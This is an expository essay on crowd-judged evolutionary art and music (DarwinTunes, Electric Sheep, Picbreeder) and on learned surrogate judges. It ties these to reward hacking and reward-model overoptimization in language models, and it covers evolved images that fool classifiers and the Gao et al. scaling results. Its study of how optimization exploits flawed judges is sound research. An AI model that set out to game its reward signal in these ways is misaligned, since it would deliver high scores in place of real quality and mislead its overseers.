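*Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes DarwinTunes, a website where the public bred eight-second loops of music. Each loop's genome was a small computer program that determined its notes, instruments and manner of playing. All the loops had the same tempo, metre and tuning.

The computer first bred the loops for 100 generations without listeners, according to New Atlas. Visitors then heard loops in random order and rated them from one to five without seeing anyone else's ratings. Once 20 loops had been rated, the computer paired the ten most popular, and each pair produced four offspring with parts of both parents' programs and some random mutations. The offspring replaced all 20 rated loops.

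The experiment ran for 2,513 generations with 6,931 listeners. In *A musical evolution*, O'Connell reports that it produced 50,480 loops, compared with the few hundred candidates that a single user can judge. Each generation replaced only 20 of the 100 loops, so the run amounts to about 500 complete replacements of the population.

MacCallum and colleagues used the crowd to run a longer search, not to make each judgement more accurate. Rating 20 loops in every generation takes about 50,000 ratings in total, or seven per listener, so a loop's survival could depend on one person's rating. The noise from individual ratings partly cancels out over many generations, because a good chord appears in many loops and many people hear it.

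Ratings drift during a run, so they aren't enough to show progress. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* describes a separate test in which people rated loops from different generations side by side. They didn't know which generation each loop came from, according to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*. Average appeal rose quickly for 500 or 600 generations and then fluctuated around a steady level.

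The researchers also used existing music-analysis software to measure rhythmic complexity and chord clarity, which is high when the notes form recognizable Western chords. Both increased, which accounts for part of the rise in appeal.

### Why the appeal stopped rising

MacCallum and colleagues analysed the plateau with the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price developed in the early 1970s. It splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

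(average w) × (change in average z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is a loop's appeal, w is the number of offspring it leaves, and Δz is how much its offspring differ from it in appeal. The selection term, the covariance Cov(w, z), is positive when more appealing loops leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(w × Δz), averages the differences in appeal between offspring and parents, weighting each parent by its number of offspring. It is negative when offspring are less appealing than their parents.

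Suppose four loops have appeal ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for an average of 2.5. The best two form a pair and have four offspring, so each counts as having two, and the other loops have none. The average w is 1, and the selection term is

(0 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 4 − 1 × 2.5 = 1.

What happens next depends on how the offspring compare with their parents' average of 3.5.

| Average appeal of offspring | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in average appeal |
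|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (same as parents) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3.0 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, listeners are still rejecting the worse half of the loops, but breeding undoes all of their work.

A plateau could also mean that listeners no longer care which loops survive, which would shrink the selection term. In *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, Baravalle and Luque (2022) explain why MacCallum and colleagues rejected this interpretation. MacCallum's team worked out how appeal depended on chord clarity and rhythm, and found that selection had plausibly stayed as strong during the plateau as before. They therefore attributed the plateau mostly to offspring inheriting their parents' appeal less faithfully.

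The likely reason is that the parts of a good loop depend on one another. Suppose one loop has its bass line and tune in one key, and another has both in a different key. Each loop sounds fine, but an offspring with the bass of one and the tune of the other will clash. If each part comes from either parent at random, this happens half the time. Mixing does less harm early on, when the parts of most loops don't fit together anyway.

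The Price equation doesn't prove this explanation. Frank (2012) notes that its second term covers every evolutionary process other than selection, and Baravalle and Luque accept that the equation alone gives no information about causes. They add that a second selective pressure could have opposed the first. The argument that listeners' preferences were not exhausted therefore depends on an analysis of two musical traits, and listeners may have cared about many others.

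### How much the plateau shows about live judges

The loops' appeal didn't collapse after 2,513 generations, but this is weak evidence that live judges resist reward hacking, because the later comparison of generations measured appeal, the same quality listeners had selected for. The fresh ratings did rule out one failure, since loops that had merely been lucky with earlier listeners would not have kept impressing later ones. But a bias that nearly all listeners share, such as overrating a strong beat, would raise both sets of ratings.

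The study also could not have detected a fall in any other quality. The loops might have become less original, or more irritating with repetition, and ratings of eight-second clips wouldn't show it. One verdict in Scientific American is that the music is listenable and danceable but "you don't want to listen to them all night". The cochlear implant patient who was delighted with a new setting before lunch had a similar problem with it by the afternoon.

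The search may not have optimized very hard, either. Once breeding lost as much appeal as selection gained, about 1,900 further generations produced no lasting improvement. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall while their reward model's score was still rising, but in DarwinTunes the score stopped rising. A breeding method that preserved its gains might have raised it further. EvoFIT, for example, returned the witness's best face unchanged to the next screen, whereas DarwinTunes discarded every parent. The plateau may therefore reflect how DarwinTunes bred its loops more than any resistance in its listeners.

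### Separating listeners' choices from the breeding rules

A trend in an evolved population may not reflect what the judges liked. In *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) argue that similar trends can arise without selection. They cite experiments in which people learned an artificial language and passed it on to others. People changed the languages as they learned them, which gave the languages basic properties of real ones without anyone choosing between them.

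*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes a related criticism of DarwinTunes. Songs could become simpler over the decades because listeners prefer simple songs or because singers forget the complicated parts. In DarwinTunes a computer did the copying, so forgetting can't explain the result, but its copying rules can also favour some kinds of music. Baravalle and Luque report that another experiment by MacCallum and colleagues showed that selection caused the early rise in appeal.

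In *µTunes*, Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014) tested for such effects by also running their program with coin tosses in place of votes. They began with 100 random melodies of up to four bars. Visitors to a website heard two melodies at a time and picked the better one, and about 7,000 choices produced 45 generations. In each generation, the top fifth of the melodies bred and their offspring replaced the bottom fifth. To breed two melodies, the program cut each at a random point and joined the beginning of one to the end of the other. It then moved one interval in one of the offspring up or down by a semitone.

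The melodies that people chose became simpler than those in the coin-toss run. Sidorov and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a melody uses few different intervals or uses some much more often than others. If a melody uses all its intervals equally often, its entropy is 1 bit with two intervals and 3 bits with eight. The chosen melodies also repeated intervals more, changed direction less and used more of the intervals that Western listeners hear as harmonious.

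Rhythms became more varied in the music evolved by public vote, but they also did in the run where coin tosses replaced votes, because the program sometimes cut a long note into two short ones. Without the coin-toss run, the whole increase would have looked like a human preference. Real votes increased the variety more than coin tosses did, so people probably did prefer varied rhythms.

There was only one run of each kind, and two runs of coin tosses would also have differed by chance. The agreement with DarwinTunes is better evidence, because the two projects represented music in very different ways yet both ended with more conventional harmony and more elaborate rhythm. The changes in the melodies' intervals had almost no correlation with the pattern in either Western classical music (0.053) or English folk music (0.050), so they don't support Sidorov and colleagues' suggestion that the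 melodies resemble classical music more.

These preferences need not be mistakes, since a simple tune is easy to follow and someone who wants a pleasant tune has good reason to choose it. If the aim were a melody worth hearing many times, voters might be using simplicity as a perceptual shortcut, but Sidorov and colleagues didn't collect a separate measure of quality that could show this.

In a later experiment, *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms* (2025), people do both the choosing and the copying, in networks of different shapes. The researchers can make either step random to remove its human bias, and independent raters then judge the creations. This lets the researchers measure how much human choosing and human copying each contribute to quality.

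### Electric Sheep and the votes of people watching a screensaver

The software artist Scott Draves created the screensaver Electric Sheep in 1999. Its animations, called sheep, are abstract patterns. highlike's *The Electric Sheep* lists it in a 2026 exhibition in São Paulo, where the description still says "the AI learns to please its human audience".

Draves's *The Interpretation of Dreams* describes the system as it worked in 2003. A string of 120 numbers specified each sheep, and viewers' idle computers shared the work of drawing it. A viewer could press the up arrow to vote for the sheep on the screen or the down arrow to vote against it. Popular sheep lived longer and were more likely to breed.

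A new sheep appeared about every five minutes, and the server had room for about 30, so the average sheep lived for around two and a half hours. Only people near a screen during that time could vote on it. More voters also didn't make the population larger, so features could still disappear by chance, as in any small population.

The voters were not a random sample of viewers. They needed a fast, permanent internet connection, which was less common then. Until late 2001, the program ran only on Linux. Voting by keyboard on Linux required modified software that few people, if any, had installed, although Linux users could vote on the website. In 12 days of March 2003, computers at 4,900 internet addresses downloaded animations, but Draves didn't try to identify individual users.

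People could also design sheep by hand and add them to the population. In *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver*, Draves (2005) studied 11 weeks of data and concluded that the system amplified its human collaborators' creativity more than it optimized. On this account, the designers supplied much of what made the sheep successful, while voting and breeding spread their ideas and produced variations. Electric Sheep is therefore a poorer test of optimization than its large audience suggests, because the best sheep could come from a designer instead of a long series of votes.

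The votes did favour certain surface features. In VICE's *Do Cyborgs Dream of Electric Sheep*, Draves describes a "Las Vegas Effect", in which sheep with very bright colours and fast motion get a lot of votes. Draves doesn't find these "flashy-trashy" sheep especially beautiful and blames the voting for appealing to the lowest common denominator.

This could be a difference in taste between an artist and the public. It could also be a recording error, because most people who see a screensaver don't vote. Suppose 1,000 people see a calm sheep and 80% of them like it, but only ten vote, eight for and two against. Another 1,000 see a flashy sheep that only 60% like, but it catches more people's attention and 50 of them vote, 30 for and 20 against. The flashy sheep wins with a net score of ten to the calm sheep's six, although fewer of its viewers liked it. The error comes from counting votes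 when some animations prompt more people to vote than others, so it can occur without a reward model and even when nobody's judgement is wrong.

The numbers in that example are invented, and Draves's remark is an observation, not a measurement. To test the explanation, researchers could show sheep to people who had to rate every one. If the preference for bright colours and fast motion disappeared, the voting system would be the likely cause of that preference.

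In *The Aesthetics and Fractal Dimension of Electric Sheep*, Draves, Abraham and colleagues (2008) compared people's votes with each sheep's fractal dimension, a measure of how intricately a pattern fills the space around it. Ratings were highest at intermediate values. If this relationship holds for new sheep, a search guided by the votes should settle at a moderate level of intricacy.

For gallery work, Draves picked a few sheep by eye from the thousands the crowd produced. He had the network redraw them at higher quality and edited them into limited editions, whose sales helped pay for the servers. This kept the flashy sheep out of the galleries, but it replaced the voters' taste with his own.

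## The same image search judged by people and by neural networks

People bred pictures on the website Picbreeder from 2008 until about 2016. Researchers have since evolved similar pictures with neural networks as the judges, in one case copying the website almost step by step. This allows a closer comparison of human and machine judges than DarwinTunes and Electric Sheep, which relied on the public's votes and so can't show how a machine judge would have steered the same search.

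### How Picbreeder draws and breeds a picture

A small network called a compositional pattern-producing network draws each Picbreeder image. For each pixel, it takes the horizontal position, the vertical position and the distance from the centre, and returns a colour or a shade of grey. It works much like the formulas in Sims's system.

Each unit of the network applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs. A unit that computes e^(−x²) returns the same value at x and −x, so its pattern is symmetrical from left to right. A sine unit makes stripes, which are also symmetrical if it takes its input from the symmetrical unit. Features added later can therefore build on earlier ones.

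Breeding starts with very small networks, so the first pictures are simple shapes and gradients. A mutation changes some of the weights (the strengths of the connections between units) and occasionally adds a new connection or unit, so the pictures can become more complicated over many generations.

On the Picbreeder website, users chose parents by eye, as in Sims's system, and could publish an image they liked (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). Anyone could then start a new search from a published image, which is called branching. By 2011, users had published more than 7,000 images after more than 140,000 generations in total.

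Like DarwinTunes, Picbreeder let a search continue after one person lost patience, but its branching also let people who disagreed take the search in different directions. An image needed only one person who liked it enough to continue from it, whereas Electric Sheep pooled its viewers' votes, so an animation needed fairly broad appeal to survive.

### What a classifier rewards

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used the same kind of network to draw images but replaced the person with a classifier. The classifier was a larger neural network trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, such as starfish and baseballs. For each category, their program stored the image that had received the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly mutated one of the stored images and ran the classifier on the result. The new image replaced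 the stored one in any category where it received higher confidence.

After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence was 88% for the stored images and 87% for real photographs that it classified correctly. But Nguyen and colleagues report that a person who didn't know the intended category would not have recognized the objects. The "starfish", for example, had the orange of a starfish and the blue of the sea. They judged the pictures themselves and did not run a naming test like those for EvoFIT.

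To recognize a starfish, a classifier needs only the features that distinguish it from the other 999 categories, and the evolved images contained little else. Many of the images repeated one element many times. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often dropped slightly, so the repetition had been raising the score.

When Nguyen and colleagues ran the classifier on images that people had bred on Picbreeder, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The drawing method therefore doesn't explain why the pictures selected by the classifier made little sense to people. The paper presents the Picbreeder images as examples and gives no overall success rate for them.

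Using several classifiers helped only somewhat. Two classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved to score highly on one of them, compared with about 19% for two different designs. As with a panel of people, averaging did not remove the errors that the classifiers shared. When the researchers evolved images against the average confidence of three classifiers, two of them very similar in design, the images still reached at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories after 4,000 generations.

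Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of the misleading images to the classifier's training data under a new label, retrained it, and repeated the search. The median confidence that the search could reach fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images under the new label. It had partly learned to reject this style of drawing, whether or not the drawing showed a real object. With a simpler classifier for handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining didn't stop the search from finding new misleading images.

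Whether these images are failures depends on what the search was meant to produce. They were bad pictures of starfish and baseballs, but apparently good abstract art. The researchers submitted some of them to a student art exhibition that accepted 35.5% of its entries, and the images won an award.

### A machine judge that people mostly agreed with

Searches judged by neural networks sometimes produce recognizable results. In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune evolved three-dimensional objects using a similar classifier. Their program drew each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidence scores, so an object that looked right from only one side scored poorly.

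They then asked 23 people to rank three pictures by how much they resembled a named category. The pictures showed an object that the classifier had confidently put in that category, one it was less sure about, and one from another category. People's rankings generally agreed with the classifier's. The group as a whole did not prefer the object from the wrong category in any of the 20 questions.

This is an easier test than naming an object without help. Nguyen and colleagues also found that people could often see why the classifier had chosen an image once they knew the category. The 20 questions covered only categories where the search had succeeded. In the better of the two long runs, 18% of categories reached an average confidence above 85%. Still, a machine judge is harder to exploit if a candidate has to score well from several angles.

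The two experiments gave people and classifiers different tasks. The classifiers scored how much an image resembled a starfish, while Picbreeder's users chose whatever images they liked. A person asked which of 15 blurry patterns looked most like a starfish might also pick the orange one on a blue background, and might later notice that it has no arms, but neither experiment tested this.

### Replacing Picbreeder's users with AI models

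*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) provides a closer comparison. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, AI systems that accept both pictures and text. Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

Each session began with 100 images from the archive of everything published so far. The model either branched from one of them or started from scratch. It then saw 15 images at a time and chose parents for each new generation. At the 20th generation, it had to publish and title an image. Separate copies of the model rated the published images from one to five, and the highest-rated ones appeared among the 100 images that later sessions could branch from. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each experiment six times with different random starting points.

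They compared the archives using four scores:

- **Semantic recall** measures how well the archive covers a list of 1,824 nouns. An AI model places words and images on a common map, and the score reflects how close each noun is to the nearest image.
- **Visual coverage** measures how much the images differ. A program picks 100 images that are far apart on a map of visual similarity, then draws equal circles around them. The score is the smallest radius at which the circles contain every image.
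- **Semantic coverage** applies the same method to one-sentence descriptions of the images, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes.
- **Tree balance** is low if users keep branching from the same few images.

| Who chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
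| Model with standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, with a quarter of its selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, with all selections within sessions random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| Model with no memory of earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model with a memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Model with a memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
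| Model with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Model with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

With standard settings, the model had a memory of one step. It produced recognizable objects but kept returning to the same ones, such as foxes and fishbones, and its archive was hardly more varied than the one built from random choices. Making a quarter of its selections random increased the variety without lowering recall, but more randomness made the images less recognizable.

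With a longer memory of 10 steps, the model published large numbers of nearly identical soda-can lids, seen from above and drawn quite realistically. The team's project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), lists the top-rated images from one such run, and all of them are can lids with the maximum rating of five. The archives from this setting had the lowest visual coverage of any in the table. No individual lid was a bad picture, but the ratings did not penalize the model for publishing near-duplicates.

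### Patterns that fooled the measure as well

To imitate a crowd of different users, Earle and colleagues had another model write 1,000 short personality descriptions. Each session began with one chosen at random, such as "You act like a coal miner digging in the dark for a gem". With 1,000 personalities, the archive's semantic coverage was 0.734, slightly higher than the human archive's 0.730.

The same archives also contained many dense, mostly grey patterns that the researchers couldn't interpret. These made up 10–20% of the images in an archive of 2,000 and were almost absent from the other experiments. Earle and colleagues liken them to adversarial attacks and, on their project page, to the misleading images that Nguyen's team evolved. The researchers suggest that one pattern may have satisfied many personalities at once.

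These patterns cast doubt on the archive's high score, which depends on descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that chose the images. If the model describes one grey pattern as a galaxy and another as a wailing siren, the descriptions will be far apart even if a person would see two similar patches of noise. The score then counts the model's mistake as variety, so it can't reveal when the same mistake affected the choice of images.

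The other scores fit this explanation. Going from 100 to 1,000 personalities raised semantic coverage by 0.024, nearly two-thirds of the gap between random choice and people. It raised visual coverage by only 0.006, less than a tenth of the gap on that measure. The descriptions therefore became much more varied, while the images barely did. The model's lead of 0.004 over people is also too small to mean much, since it is less than a third of the standard error of the model's score.

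The patterns seem to be partly an effect of using a large crowd of simulated users, and not only of what some personalities wanted. At least five of the 40 example personalities that the paper lists do ask for something similar, such as kaleidoscopes, fractals or bad television reception. But the experiments with 10 and 100 personalities drew on the same pool, so a similar share of their users should have had such tastes, and the patterns hardly appeared there.

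Earle and colleagues propose having a model describe each pattern several times to see whether its descriptions are stable, but a model can repeat the same mistake. They also suggest using people as judges, which would be a better check. If people who hadn't seen the titles gave descriptions as varied as the model's, the high score would be more convincing.

### Trying to breed a known picture again

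Picbreeder's best-known image is a skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who chose them weren't trying to make a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a search that aimed at such an image from the start could find it again.

The experiment used six Picbreeder images as targets and ran the site's own breeding software with a formula in place of the user. The formula compared each candidate with the target pixel by pixel. Each run had a population of 150 instead of 15 and could last up to 30,000 generations.

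| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
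| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

The skull took 74 generations on Picbreeder, so the people who bred it saw at most 74 × 15 = 1,110 images. Each automated run could produce 4.5 million images, and all 20 failed.

Woolley and Stanley argue that the formula discarded the necessary intermediate steps. A dish doesn't look like a skull, so a search that rewards resemblance to a skull won't favor it. A formula that measured resemblance better would give the dish an even lower score. Picbreeder's users kept it because they liked it as a dish.

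The search failed because it got stuck, not because it hacked its reward. A candidate can get a perfect score only by matching the target, so the formula had no false optimum to exploit. The experiment also doesn't show that people are better judges than the formula. Woolley and Stanley note that Picbreeder's users, too, became frustrated when they arrived with a fixed goal, and that breeding the skull again from scratch is "virtually impossible" even for a person.

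The comparison with 74 generations is also biased against the formula, because the researchers chose the skull as the target after it had appeared on Picbreeder. A search is much less likely to reach an image named in advance than to reach some recognizable image. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that Picbreeder found the skull only once, but reply that the site kept producing other recognizable things, including cars, dolphins and apples. This is good evidence that an undirected search finds interesting pictures, but their experiment didn't test whether a machine judge without a fixed target could do the same.

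### Cleaner networks behind the pictures

Picbreeder's users saw only pictures, never the networks that produced them, so the networks' organization shows what happened to a quality that nobody deliberately selected. The networks turned out surprisingly well organized. One might have expected selection for appearance alone to harm them, much as the judge's reward for polish reduced quality in the earlier example of the writer with limited effort.

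Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the original skull network with one trained to draw the same picture. To make the second network, they rearranged the original into layers without changing what it computed, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts all the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The trained network's picture looked identical to the original.

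Inside the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and continued through the later ones. Changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, the two halves matched only in the final picture, and changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization "fractured" and "entangled", meaning it handles one idea in several separate places and mixes unrelated ideas. They chose examples that showed both networks at their best, but also published the results for every weight.

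Users may have selected for well-organized networks without knowing it. A user who picks a skull next sees its mutated offspring. Most offspring of a badly organized network are a mess, but many offspring of a well-organized one are still skulls, some with a new expression, which gives the user good reason to continue. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) found that Picbreeder's networks were more modular and hierarchical than chance would produce. Images whose networks had these properties also tended to have more published descendants.

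This seems to me the most encouraging result for live judging in the Picbreeder research, because selection improved a quality that nobody could see. But that quality affected what users saw next. Selection would not correct a hidden flaw that never changed the later screens, like the chewing problems of an attractive face with a small jaw.

Human judgement may not be necessary for this effect. Kumar and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the order in which features appeared, the networks' gradual growth and the lack of a fixed target. Woolley and Stanley evolved networks towards fixed targets, and these had more connections than the originals even though they grew in the same way.

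Earle and colleagues examined a skull bred by a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When they changed the skull's weights, the image usually remained a skull and changed fairly smoothly, but they found no single weight that controlled the mouth or an eye. This skull therefore falls between the other two. Gemini was one of the weaker judges and filled much of its archive with abstract patterns. One rough skull is little evidence, but it suggests that gradual breeding can produce some of this order even when the judge is poor.

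### Why the human archive looks better

Earle and colleagues consider the human archive more varied and evocative than anything their models produced. Part of the difference may come from which images were published. People could leave without publishing, and by 2011 the site had almost 90,000 visits but only about 7,000 published images. The models had to publish an image at the end of every session. Models that were allowed to choose when to publish stopped early and published many near-duplicates.

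People may also have optimized less hard. Half of the human sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, although one lasted 765, and branching often sent the next search in a new direction. The classifier's images went through 5,000 generations under a fixed set of scores. But a machine judge can fail without hard optimization. The digit classifier gave unrecognizable images 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. The vision-language models had sessions of 20 generations, close to the human average of 22, and some still filled their archives with noise. It is still unknown how people's choices would hold up over thousands of generations towards one goal.

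The lack of a fixed goal can explain why people found the skull and the formula didn't, but it explains the unrecognizable images less well. The search by Nguyen's team could also change direction, because an image that began in one category could take over another, yet it still produced unrecognizable pictures. The three-dimensional objects evolved towards the same kind of fixed categories, and people could match many of them to their labels. Earle's models also had a goal, since they were instructed to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder's users had no such instruction, so the replication changed both the judge and the task.

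Differences between people account for some of the human archive's variety. Giving the model 1,000 personalities closed about three-quarters of the gap in visual coverage between the standard model and people. But it barely changed semantic recall, and the search produced the grey patterns. The simulated users also weren't independent judges, since the same model interpreted the images for all of them.

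The best evidence that the quality of judgement matters comes from comparing machine judges. Earle and colleagues ran the same search with several models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced recognizable objects, smaller Gemini models drifted towards dense patterns, and two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL produced almost nothing but noise. The drawing method and search length were the same, so the difference most likely came from the judges. Newer models weren't necessarily better judges, since Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on semantic recall and often returned to mushrooms.

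People would probably do better than Qwen3-VL at this task, since a person can usually see that a patch of noise isn't a fox. It's less clear that they would do better than the best current models. There is only one human archive, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary with another group of users. The claim that its images are better is based on the researchers' impressions and on scores computed by models.

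A fairer test would give people and models the same starting images, the same instruction to breed an image of a starfish, and the same number of generations. Other people would then try to name the results without knowing the target. Repeating this with increasingly long searches would show whether people also end up with an orange blur on a blue background or keep selecting images with arms.

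## Models trained to replace the person's ratings

The classifiers and vision-language models that judged evolved pictures were trained on other data before the search began. A model can also learn from the ratings a user gives during a search, then replace the user as rater when the user gets tired. IEC researchers have built such surrogates since the early 1990s, and they ran into several problems that later appeared with reward models.

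### Predicting a user's ratings

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, set out to automate Sims's way of breeding pictures. A person first bred images by choosing the ones they preferred, and neural networks of five different designs learned those preferences. Evolution could then continue on a network's scores, with the aim of producing pictures like those the person would have bred. Baluja and colleagues describe both successes and shortcomings, and Machado, Cardoso and colleagues write in *Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists* that Baluja's team itself found the results disappointing.

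A similar attempt with music went worse. *Life with GenJam* (Biles, 1999) describes a program that improvises jazz solos from two populations, one of 64 measures and one of 48 four-measure phrases. While the program plays, a human mentor types "g" for good or "b" for bad. Each "g" adds a point to the measure and the phrase just heard, and each "b" subtracts one. In every generation, new material replaces half of each population.

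In *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) trained a network on material that mentors had already scored, so that it could remove unmusical melodies before anyone had to listen to them. They reported that the approach failed.

One reason may be how GenJam collected scores. Some mentors tapped a key on every beat and others only once every several measures, so two equally good measures could get very different scores. This did little harm to the breeding, because the program drew four candidates at random and bred the best two, using only their order. Biles notes that a lead of one point worked as well as a lead of 30. But a network that learns to predict the scores has to treat the difference between one point and 30 as a difference in the music.

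Biles (2002), in *GenJam in Transition*, reports that GenJam later dropped scores and relied instead on breeding rules that nearly always produced acceptable phrases. *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) returned to the idea of replacing human ratings with neural networks, using newer ones. They could stand in for human feedback in a GenJam-style program, but they "still suffer in many areas".

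Takagi describes simpler surrogates, including a program that predicted the ratings of 200 new candidates from their distance to candidates the user had already rated and displayed only the best 10. This let the search consider 20 times as many candidates without more effort from the user. However, an ordinary distance weights every feature equally, even though changing the eyebrows or mouth affects the impression of a face much more than changing the hair. The drift in users' rating scales is also a problem, because the surrogate treats early and late ratings as equivalent. One program that sorted the display by predicted rating did well in simulations but did not significantly reduce fatigue in a test with real users.

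Another project in Takagi's survey was structured much like RLHF. A user watched a robot and shone a light on its sensors when it did something undesirable. The program turned these signals into a model of what the user wanted, then used that model to continue training without the user.

### Learning from comparisons

*Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (Llorà, Sastry and colleagues, 2005) avoided numerical ratings. In the University of Illinois' patent on the method, *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, the program shows the user two candidates at a time, and the user picks the better one or calls it a tie. The program then ranks each candidate by the number of candidates it beats, directly or through a chain of comparisons, minus the number that beat it.

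Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and A then beats C. A is also counted as beating D, because C beat D, so A gets 3 points. C gets 0, B gets −1 and D gets −2. The ranking puts C ahead of B although the user never compared them, so it is partly guesswork.

A standard statistical method, support vector regression, then learns to predict these ranks from the candidates' features. Evolution runs on the predictions alone for a while, then the program adds the best results to the user's next comparisons. On a simple test problem, the user had to make three to seven times fewer evaluations. The program can also detect inconsistency by finding loops in the comparisons, where the user prefers A to B, B to C and then C to A. Such loops may be a sign of fatigue.

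The patent requires the learned score to keep candidates in the order the user gave and to make useful predictions beyond the candidates already seen. Averaging the ratings of the nearest known candidates can fail at both. Suppose quality is a single number, and the user has rated candidates at 40, 42 and 45. Averaging all three gives a new candidate at 41 an estimate of 42.3, which ranks it above the one at 42. The average also can't exceed 45, so it can't guide the search toward anything better.

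A surrogate that extrapolates solves this problem, but a search can exploit the extrapolation. If a user has preferred slightly brighter pictures so far, a linear surrogate scores a blank white one highest. Llorà's method limits the damage because the white picture soon appears in a comparison, where the user can reject it.

A surrogate can also fail because people disagree. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tried to predict how users would score designs for a vibrating part of a microscopic machine. Their fuzzy system, which used only four rules with gradual rather than yes-or-no conditions, predicted the user's score correctly 77% of the time on average. They equate this with a 51% reduction in the user's effort.

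They also trained four standard machine-learning classifiers. These did well in validation but not on the user test data, because users scored the designs so differently. Hornby (2012) later developed a system that learns to predict both which of two designs is better and how well a design would score. It sped up the search in the one domain tested.

When good designs are rare, a predictor with 77% accuracy can approve mostly bad ones. Suppose 5% of designs are good and the predictor classifies good and bad designs correctly 77% of the time. It approves 3.85% of all designs correctly and 21.85% by mistake, so only 15% of the designs it approves are good. These mistakes waste some of the user's time if the user still judges the approved designs, but if the predictor alone decides which designs reproduce, most of the parents are bad.

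### How quality rises and falls in language models

RLHF uses the same kind of surrogate for much longer searches. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found formulas for how quality changes along the way. They measured how far a chatbot had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero if the probabilities of its outputs haven't changed. For a system that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score,

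KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gain in true quality was approximately

d × (α − β × d) when picking the best of n answers, and

d × (α − β × log d) with reinforcement learning.

"True quality" here means the score from the large reward model that stood in for people. The constant α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly the improvement wears off. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gain from picking the best of n answers would rise roughly in proportion to d, and β would be close to zero. A positive β therefore suggests that the reward model used to pick answers becomes less reliable among those it scores highest.

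With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.90 when picking the best of 16 answers and peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150. It then falls to 0.81 for the best of 10,000 and 0.38 for the best of a million, while the score the reward model gives keeps rising.

Larger reward models and more training data improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the quality the chatbot reached at a given distance from that model.

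Rafailov and colleagues also saw their DPO models improve and then get worse. They found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits DPO and the two related methods too, and they point out that these methods only loosely constrain a chatbot's answers outside the training data.

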